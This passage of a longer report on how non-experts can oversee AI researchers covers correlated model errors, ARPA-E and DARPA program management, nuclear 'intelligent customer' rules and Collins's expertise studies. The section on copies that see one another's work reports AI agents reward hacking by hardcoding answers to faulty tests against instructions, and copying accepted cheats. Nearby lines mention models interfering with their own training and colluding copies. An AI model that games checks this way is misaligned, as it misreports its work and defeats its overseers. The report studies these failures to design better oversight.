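Letting the copies discuss their answers did not help much either. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error had not changed. Copies that revised their answers alone improved just as much. The consensus was no reason for more confidence, as with the grant review panels that reached agreement by discussion.

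Most of these models were small, and the correlation depends on the questions, so 0.906 may not apply to the strongest models or to research. But repeated attempts also do little to improve stronger models' results on other tasks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 missed two of 77 questions from the US law school admission test on its first attempt. The majority answer from five attempts was wrong on the same two questions.

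Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two models and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same problem. In all ten comparisons, the wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the share that matched rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems a model got wrong more than half the time, from about 37% to 14%, so it is well worth using. But when a reasoning model does make a mistake, asking it again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

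A model's agreement with itself can be a poor sign that it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 repeated answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, according to Althoubi, the older model GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

### Nine judges from seven families

Models from different companies might do better than copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two tests, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In a third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items, and 100 people had answered every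 item. Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct.

| Test | Panel right | Best single model right | Effective opinions: nine models | Effective opinions: ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |

On the first set, the panel of nine was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine panel members were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any test, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

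The panel was still right more often when it was unanimous. On the first set, it was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed, and on 63.1% of the others. But a principal who relied on the theorem alone would expect a unanimous panel to be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, and this one was wrong about once in eleven.

The comparison with the best member also slightly understates the panel's value, because someone who cannot evaluate the answers doesn't know which member is best. The average member was right 67.5% of the time on the first set, so counting votes was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a member at random.

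The human figures look much better, but they are rough. Kohli drew ten answers per item from the pool of 100 people instead of following the same ten people through the test, which treats the people as interchangeable. The majority of the same 100 people also defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most of them shared would count as correct. A misconception that the models shared would count as an error unless most of the people held it too.

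### Better models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a much larger scale, in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

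More accurate models agree more often because they are right more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this and still finds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. It also finds that models favor answers from models that resemble them. One large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, even though the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which need no judge.

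Newer models show the pattern too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

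Some of this convergence is probably harmless. As models stop missing easy questions, their remaining mistakes are concentrated on hard or badly worded ones, which often have one tempting wrong answer. Fewer errors may also get through overall. If a model errs in 20% of cases and its checker misses half of those errors, 10% of cases contain an undetected error. If a later model errs in 5% of cases and its checker misses four-fifths of those errors, the figure falls to 4%. The developer is better off, but the checker now catches a fifth of errors instead of half, so its approval adds less assurance.

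### Ten papers with one assumption

Sound papers can also share an error if they rest on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that has written ten papers, each with evidence that the system's successor is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose the developer initially thinks the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. A model that isn't scheming would certainly pass each paper's test, and a scheming one would have a one-in-three chance of passing each. If the ten tests are independent, passing them all puts the odds against scheming at 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would also pass all ten tests. The odds fall to about 20 to 1. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change the odds. A study of the theory itself that reduced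 the chance that it is wrong from 5% to 1% would raise them to about 100 to 1.

The developer can make this calculation only if it knows that the papers share the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect some links between papers to be obvious, as when two papers use the same tool, and others to remain unknown. Links can come from the AI system's weights and training, from biases that human reviewers share, or from methods that the whole field uses. They can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relies on the assumption that models can't do this becomes doubtful at once.

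Comparing papers two at a time doesn't always reveal the link either. Suppose two coin tosses decide whether three papers are wrong. The first paper is wrong if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin does, and the third if the two coins match. Any two of these papers are independent, so the formula counts three full opinions. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent papers would be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds a similar effect. On open-ended questions, correlations between pairs understate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all the models fail together. When they do, no method of choosing among their answers can help.

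A partial remedy, taken from the theory of safety cases, is to map which conclusions depend on which assumptions. A manager who could not assess any of the ten papers could still use the map to find the assumption that would undermine the most papers if it were false, and commission a study of it. But she would probably have to ask the AI researcher to draw the map, and it may not notice an assumption that all its copies make.

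### Copies that see one another's work

So far, this section has covered copies that work separately. AI researchers often work in teams and read one another's results, so one copy's behavior can change how the others behave.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

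The rise from 7% to 94% somewhat overstates the effect of the example. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file copied it anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the work of six neighbors without any marks. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

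Most of these experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Other models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

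Vaid found that 20% of agents cheated when an honest agent had warned the team in the chat and nothing had marked the cheat as accepted. When the file had already marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. These results suggest that developers should circulate warnings before a check approves the work, and make sure that the check is hard to fool.

The developer can also replace the team, which few employers can do after every task. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The developer can also collect each copy's opinion before it sees another's answer. This keeps slips and bad examples from spreading, but it doesn't correct misconceptions the copies had from the start. These problems can all arise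 without the copies planning anything together, and copies that deliberately colluded would be even less useful as a check.

### Models from other families

The obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than one would expect. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

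p² + ρp(1 − p)

Using more accurate checkers can help more than using checkers whose errors are less correlated. If p is 20% and the correlation is 0.36, both checkers accept about 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8%, while halving p and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to about 4%.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tried to read from 15 models' internal activity whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Kohli similarly found that two judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors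 than two from different families. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families.

The checker's model family matters more when a model produced the work being checked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, a little more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong solutions that they or models in their family had written. In the studies by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues, the models judged claims that none of them had written. Checking an AI researcher's paper is more like the task Lu and colleagues studied, so there is a good case for using a checker from another family.

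A panel of different models can also do well on a task with clear right answers. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check 12,726 labels, for example by judging whether a product description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 combinations were worth only about 2.6 independent opinions, but their majority vote was more accurate than any single combination. Among panels with three votes, using one prompt on each of three model families was more accurate than using three prompts on one family (91.8% against 89.9%). These figures slightly overstate the panel's accuracy, because when it agreed with the original label, the researchers usually accepted the label without a human check.

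### New information, people and known answers

Rewording the question for each copy seems to help little, though it is cheaper than buying another model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found no benefit. With eight attempts each, a stronger model beat a weaker one by eight points, while different prompts changed the score by at most two.

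New information should help more. A hundred copies that read the same flawed data are in the same position as the analysts who read a hundred reports from one Iraqi informant. A copy that repeats the experiment with new data can discover that the first result was a fluke, even though it has the same weights as the copy that reported that result. But it may still misinterpret both results in the same way.

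People have different misconceptions from one another, so they are useful even where they are less able than AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, did better than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But two AI reviewers from different companies made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, so they may have converged on the most obvious ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no person had made, so an editor would do best to use both human and AI reviewers.

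Under the formula, one independent human reviewer of equal accuracy would add one full opinion to the hundred copies, nine times as much as the last 99 copies combined. But she has to be able to follow the work, and she has to judge it directly, because if she reads only a copy's summary she will miss whatever the copy left out.

The best protection is to compare some of the answers with the truth. A developer can give copies a thousand questions with known answers and calculate ρ from their errors. Few employers could do this with a committee. If one copy has a misconception, the others almost certainly have it too, so the developer needs to find it only once. Scarinci and colleagues sent experts the 1,416 cases where the panel disagreed with the original label, and had an expert check a sample of 400 where the panel agreed with it. The expert overturned 12 of the 400, but none of the 100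 where the panel had been unanimous. That is reassuring, but a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce no errors in 100 cases.

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same error, and a developer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models answer yes only to the second question, their answers are consistent but wrong, and the check misses the error.

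Known answers are also little help in finding which new answers are wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič used known answers to correct each model's general tendency to estimate too high or too low. This removed that bias, but the models' shared errors on particular questions were as large as before. For alignment claims that nobody can check, a developer would have to rely on the error correlation it measured on other questions, and the true correlation could be higher.

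## Program managers and specialist contractors

A principal who wants different approaches to a problem can pay several laboratories to work on it at the same time, and hire someone who knows the field to decide which should continue. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) works this way. The government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to avoid further technological surprises. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year, all of it spent on research outside the agency.

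### From the pitch to the final exam

Suppose a physicist joins DARPA for four years and wants ships to be able to navigate without satellites. She first has to persuade her office director and the agency's director. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that George Heilmeier wrote for this purpose when he ran the agency in the 1970s. She has to say without jargon what she is trying to do, then explain how people do it today and where that falls short. She also has to explain what is new in her approach, why it should work and who would care. Finally, she has to give the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the midterm and final "exams" that would show success.

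An admiral who knows no physics can judge several of the answers, such as whether the navy needs the device and what test would convince him. He cannot judge why the approach should work, so a fluent pitch could satisfy him on all eight questions and still be wrong about the physics. ARPA-H (2024), a health agency built on the same model, added two questions, including one about how people might misperceive or misuse the program.

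If the directors agree, the physicist turns her aim into a numerical target. She might require a navigation system to locate a ship to within a mile after a week without satellites. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, set such a target in 2010 for an electricity storage program that funded only proposals projecting a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues report that the industry has since adopted the figure as a benchmark.

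Next she chooses the teams, and DARPA doesn't require her to consult outside reviewers. An ARPA-E program might divide $30 million among ten teams. The physicist would want teams with different approaches, such as better gyroscopes, clouds of cold atoms, and maps of the Earth's magnetic field. If cold atoms prove too delicate for a ship, only one approach fails. She can also compare the teams, which gives her reason to doubt a contractor who says the target is impossible when a rival is already halfway there.

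The teams report to the program manager every quarter, and she visits their laboratories. There she may notice things a report leaves out, such as a device that works only when its inventor adjusts it. At go/no-go reviews, a team that has missed an agreed milestone can lose the rest of its money. DARPA relied on these reviews under Heilmeier and under Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2008, but in the 1960s and 1990s it depended more on picking the right people.

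Since the manager wants her own program to succeed, someone else should run the final test. In the late 1980s and 1990s, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored DARPA-funded speech-recognition systems on recordings the developers had not heard.

| Step | What the manager must understand | What she can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Why earlier attempts failed and why this one might not | Whether the navy needs the result |
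| Choosing teams | Whether the approaches would fail for different reasons | The detailed designs |
| Reports and visits | Whether a delay comes from bad luck, a bad idea or a bad team | The experiments |
| Go/no-go review | Whether the milestone still leads to the goal | Measuring whether the team met it |
| Final exam | Which test resembles real use | Running the test |

A layperson couldn't do the work in the left-hand column. One DARPA manager compared the job to conducting an orchestra, where the conductor plays no instrument but has to understand them all. ARPA-E calls its program managers "program directors", and the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that all 32 it studied had research doctorates in science or engineering. The non-experts in this arrangement are the members of Congress and cabinet secretaries who set the agency's mission and budget. They have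 hired somebody to judge for them, and the method gives them little protection if they hire badly. Managers also leave after three to five years, often before anyone knows whether their programs worked. The turnover brings in new ideas, but Azoulay and colleagues point out that a program's failure may not affect the manager's next job.

### How ARPA-E's directors used their power

Researchers rarely see such an agency's internal records. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney obtained ARPA-E's, and the National Academies' assessment draws on their analysis.

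The directors used their own judgment. Almost half (49%) of the projects they chose would not have been funded if the agency had selected proposals by review score alone. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed. In later work, Goldstein and Kearney found that these choices did not significantly harm short-term performance.

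Once a project was running, its director rated it each quarter as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (a major milestone missed, perhaps for good). Of all the quarterly ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again the next quarter, a 29% chance of turning yellow and a 5% chance of turning green. If only the current color matters, the chance that it is green two quarters later is

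66% × 5% + 29% × 21% + 5% × 78% ≈ 13%

where 21% and 78% are the chances that a yellow project and a green one are green a quarter later.

Directors stopped only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, and all but three of those were red at the time. (The assessment describes all 440 as completed but elsewhere gives the number of completed projects as 234, so the rate may be nearer 11%.) Directors changed projects much more often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The directors may have correctly identified weak projects, but the cuts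 may also have disrupted good ones.

The law requires directors to recommend ending projects that don't meet expectations, according to the National Academies. A termination rate of 6% could mean that directors chose projects well, that the threat of termination kept teams working, or that directors were too lenient.

Most projects (70%) changed directors at least once, and these were no more likely than the others to end early or finish red. That is surprising for a model built around talented managers. Support contractors who stay on through the change may explain it, the replacements may have been just as good, or individual directors may matter less than the agency believes.

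### Where the model suits, and whether it works

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits a fairly narrow range of research. The goal has to be measurable. The technology should already exist but have had little work done on it and have a lot of room to improve. Private firms should also face obstacles to developing it, such as the huge cost of building a first power plant. Azoulay and colleagues would not use the model for high-energy physics, which has no practical target, or for small improvements to established products. They also doubt that it suits the US BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand.

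DARPA's admirers credit it with the internet and satellite navigation. Those are the most impressive results of an agency that has spent billions of dollars over many decades. Azoulay and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the National Academies' assessment, concede that a proper evaluation of the model "remains elusive". The model is hard to evaluate because a single great success can justify many failures and may take decades to appear.

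The evidence for ARPA-E is better. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a second National Academies review, which found that companies with ARPA-E awards later got more patents and more outside funding than rejected applicants. Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion led to more than $20 billion in further funding.

However, the successful companies received money as well as close management, and ARPA-E's directors had picked them. If directors are good at spotting promising companies, those companies will do better than the rejected ones even if the management is useless. To isolate the effect of management, the agency would have to give similar projects the same money and closely manage only some of them. Azoulay and colleagues suggest something close to this, varying how long directors serve and how often they review projects. The Howard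 Hughes Medical Institute, which gives biologists money and freedom, also compares well with ordinary grants, so close management is not the only way to get good research. The evidence supports ARPA-E's choice of projects and its funding, taken together, but is much weaker support for go/no-go reviews.

### Polaris and its charts

In the late 1950s the US Navy built Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from under water. The project became famous for a planning method called PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. For each task, engineers estimated the shortest, most likely and longest time it might take, and a formula combined the three:

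(shortest + 4 × most likely + longest) / 6

If a nozzle would take 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst, its expected time was (4 + 4 × 6 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks. A computer then added up the expected times along each chain of tasks, and the longest total gave the expected completion date for the missile.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky studied the Polaris project in a 1972 book, which Engwall (2012) reviews in detail in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*. Sapolsky concluded that the computers, colored charts and fast-talking publicists did little for planning but were very effective at winning money and priority for the office in charge and keeping government auditors away. It "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", he wrote, as long as people believed in them (quoted in Laufer, 2014). Laufer also cites Davies and Hobday,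 who later found that the builders of Polaris did not actually use PERT to build it.

Polaris succeeded, and the charts may have helped by letting the engineers work undisturbed. But the auditors were there on behalf of the people paying for the missile, and they stopped checking the work because of the charts.

Charts can also mislead when everyone fills them in honestly. Suppose the guidance system, the motor and the warhead each have an even chance of being ready within 24 months, so the chart gives 24 months for the missile. If the delays are unrelated, the chance that all three parts are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

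Another weakness of ARPA-E's color ratings is that the director who rates a project can also change its milestones. A red project may turn green because the team caught up or because the director changed the milestones. The National Academies could not work out how these changes affected the ratings, partly because the agency had not systematically recorded the reasons for them. Anyone who judges progress from a dashboard should ask to see the original milestones next to the current ones, with a reason for each change. They should also pick a few green items at random and ask someone to show them that they work. These checks matter more with AI researchers, which can fill in a detailed dashboard for hundreds of projects with almost no effort, so a neat record is no longer a sign that anyone took care over the work.

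### Britain pays for AI scientists

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched in 2023, has tried staged funding on AI. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) offered up to £500,000 for nine months to teams that already had an AI system able to propose hypotheses, design experiments, have them run in a laboratory and interpret the results. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports 245 applications, more than for any earlier call. The agency doubled the call's budget to £6 million and funded 12 projects. The United States is spending on a larger scale. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of a program that applies AI to science. The program makes separate awards for a first and a second phase.

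ARIA asked each team for one problem it was confident its system could solve and a harder one that the system might fail to solve. This lets an official who knows no chemistry learn whether a team's confidence is justified. The team then had to deliver a hypothesis with the first experiments prepared, then early results, and then a final report. ARIA could end the contract with 30 days' notice if a team didn't deliver.

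ARIA also planned to visit each team once to verify that the AI was doing the work, and the final report had to state what people had done. The concern was that people might quietly be doing the AI's job, whereas funders usually worry that a contractor has cut corners. An official can check who did the work without understanding the experiment, but doing so won't establish whether the conclusion is right.

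ARIA told an applicant that it would pay teams even if their experiment failed, as long as they reported fairly and gave evidence of the work. This removes an obvious reason to make a failure look better than it was. Teams still had a reason to do well, because ARIA had said that the call might lead to longer partnerships.

ARIA has also run its own tests. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) examines whether AI systems can infer new rules or only work out consequences of what they saw in training. Because the test worlds have invented laws, their designers know the right answers and know that no model has read them.

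ARIA could manage these projects much like any others because it insisted on real laboratory experiments, which take time, and because it was paying organizations that wanted more work from it. An AI company that runs its own models on its own computers often has neither advantage.

### When a stage takes an afternoon

Suppose ten teams each need three stages of funding, at $1 million a stage. Funding all of them to the end costs $30 million. If the program manager stops five teams after the first stage and three more after the second, she spends $17 million (10 + 5 + 2) and saves $13 million. Now suppose AI researchers do the same work for $100 a stage. Stopping eight of them on the same schedule saves $1,300, which may be less than the cost of the manager's time, so she might as well let all ten finish.

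Stopping early still saves money where the work needs something slow or expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Training a large AI model is closer to the biomedical case.

A bigger problem is the manager's limited attention. An ARPA-E director with 20 projects has about 80 quarterly reviews a year. Ten AI projects that each finish a stage every six hours would give her 40 reviews a day, and she would soon be approving them unread. She would do better to hold only a few reviews, before steps that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a large training run, wider access to the company's systems, or the use of a result in a released model. These reviews would serve to prevent harm rather than to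 save money.

AI researchers' speed also makes it easier to pass a milestone by luck, through repeated runs like those in Owen and Bye's test. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing, 50 independent attempts in a day give it a 92% chance of passing at least once. The manager has to limit the number of attempts or reserve a fresh test for the review.

Threatening to withhold funding for the next stage won't motivate a model that has no stake in renewal. The advantage is that such a model also lacks a contractor's financial reason to negotiate easy milestones and hide problems, though it may have a similar reason if its training rewarded it for passing reviews.

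Using several teams is also harder than it looks, because ten copies of one model are much closer to one team than to ten. Some of the work also has no milestone to set. A developer can aim to halve the rate at which a model flatters its users, but understanding why a model behaves as it does is more like the BRAIN Initiative in having no such target.

An AI developer can check whether it stops the right projects much more easily than ARPA-E can. When the agency ends a project, the team breaks up, and nobody finds out whether the project would have recovered. A developer can save an AI project's files and notes and resume it later. It can also let a random sample of the projects that a manager wants to stop continue. If 30 out of 100 succeed, she has been rejecting good ideas, and the developer can change how she decides. The National Academies thought that such a control group would be extremely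 difficult to create in a government program. An AI company would need only some computing time, but the method works only for projects whose success somebody can recognize at the end.

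## Keeping enough knowledge in-house

DARPA gets its expertise from program managers who leave after a few years. A nuclear power station's operator can't do that, because somebody has to understand the plant for decades. Operators still contract out a lot of their design, analysis and maintenance. Regulators therefore expect them to be "informed customers", with enough expertise to specify, question and accept specialist work.

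### What a nuclear operator has to know

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls such a buyer an "intelligent customer". According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, an operator must know when it needs outside work and be able to specify it. It must also set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

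Suppose a contractor writes the safety case for a reactor's cooling pumps. The operator's staff have to make sure that the contractor is qualified and used a suitable method, the correct data and the correct assumptions. They have to understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. They don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. The transport minister couldn't do any of this for her signalling system. If her department employed a few people who could, someone working for her would understand page 900, even though she still wouldn't.

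An operator that can evaluate a contractor's work can also refuse it, provided it has an alternative. ONR therefore wants operators to plan for losing a contractor, especially where only one person or firm can do the job. When a company builds a new station, the reactor's designer at first knows far more about it than the company does. ONR expects the company to acquire that knowledge in stages, so that it relies less on the designer as the project advances.

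The guide relies on experience rather than experiments. It lists accidents that decisions about contractors directly helped cause, such as the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. These cases show that poor control of contractors can be dangerous, but they don't show how much in-house knowledge is enough.

### Talking like a physicist

ONR assumes that people can judge work they could not do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialty, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about it with those who do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with specialists. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that managers of large technical projects rely mainly on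 interactional expertise, and so do peer reviewers, who have rarely done the exact work they are judging.

Collins acquired his among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometers long. Collins had heard from a disaffected LIGO scientist that the project needed to do more basic research on noise first. Barish replied that a 40-meter prototype had already got the noise low enough, and that a detector a hundred times as long would get the rest of the sensitivity it needed from its length.

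Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector that the large version would need. It had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he thought this would be a matter of hard work and not a fundamental obstacle. Collins could not have calculated the noise, but he had found the step in the argument that the prototype didn't support. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish's confidence was justified. A customer with conversational expertise can ask the right question but may still need a specialist to answer it.

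Collins later tested himself with an imitation game, in which someone tries to pass as a member of another group. A physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two thought he was the physicist. However, the rules banned mathematical questions, and the organizers edited out signs of writing style. In a similar test, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, and the reverse is seldom true.

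A retest in 2015 also measured who could recognize a good answer, which makes it more useful to a principal. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes how four groups marked answers to eight new questions without knowing who had written them. The highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
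|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The social scientists without any background gave everyone about the same mark, so a minister who relied on them would have chosen her experts almost at random. Those who knew something of the field separated the experts from the rest, and Collins separated them by at least ten points. General training in science was a poor substitute for knowing the field, as one of the two physicists from another university gave marks that were close to random. No column has more than four markers, and the last has only Collins, so the exact figures mean little, but they support Wentworth's view that partial knowledge helps a client.

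### How the knowledge fades

By 2015 Collins was seeing much less of the physicists. On one question, about the advantages of building a detector underground, he was sure that they had got it wrong. He thought the main advantage was escaping the changing gravitational pull of the air as the wind moves it. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He learned this only after many inquiries. An in-house expert who loses touch with a field may feel as confident as before.

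Collins had also lost track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer whose claims other physicists no longer believed, published a paper that looked respectable. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it. An outsider could not have told from the text that the paper was safe to ignore.

Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, maintain that a person can learn to understand tennis from conversation alone. They are replying to Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima, who argue that all deep understanding depends on practice. Collins and Evans accept that if nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn from. Their theory therefore allows some people to understand work without doing it, as long as others do it and talk about it.

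### Apollo's builders and buyers

NASA's Apollo program used both in-house and contractor expertise. According to the historian Roger Launius, 80% to 90% of the agency's budget went to contractors. The number of contractor employees working for NASA grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while the agency's own staff reached about 36,000.

Wernher von Braun ran the center in Alabama responsible for the Saturn rockets. Roger Bilstein's history of these rockets quotes von Braun's view that NASA's engineers had to keep doing hands-on work to spend public money sensibly and earn the respect of contractors. The center built the lowest stages of the first two Saturn V rockets to fly, and Boeing built the later ones. An engineer who has built a fuel tank knows roughly how long the next one should take and where the welds are likely to fail. If a contractor gives her an implausible schedule,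 she can explain why she doubts it.

Apollo is one program, and it also had a lot of money and a goal everybody understood, so we can't tell how much the hands-on work contributed. That work also didn't catch every error. In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in a spacecraft that a contractor had built under NASA's supervision, and the agency later lost two Space Shuttles despite its engineers' expertise.

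### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has to decide whether an aircraft manufacturer's work is acceptable. US law lets it delegate part of that job to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. It did this extensively with the Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017. One of these planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

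Flight-control software called MCAS played a part in both crashes. It pushes a plane's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it, and it could then activate repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull the nose up.

After the second crash, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own in a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how the FAA came to know too little about MCAS. Boeing had first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe the change, and its description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The FAA received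 only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The FAA had planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated the review to Boeing.

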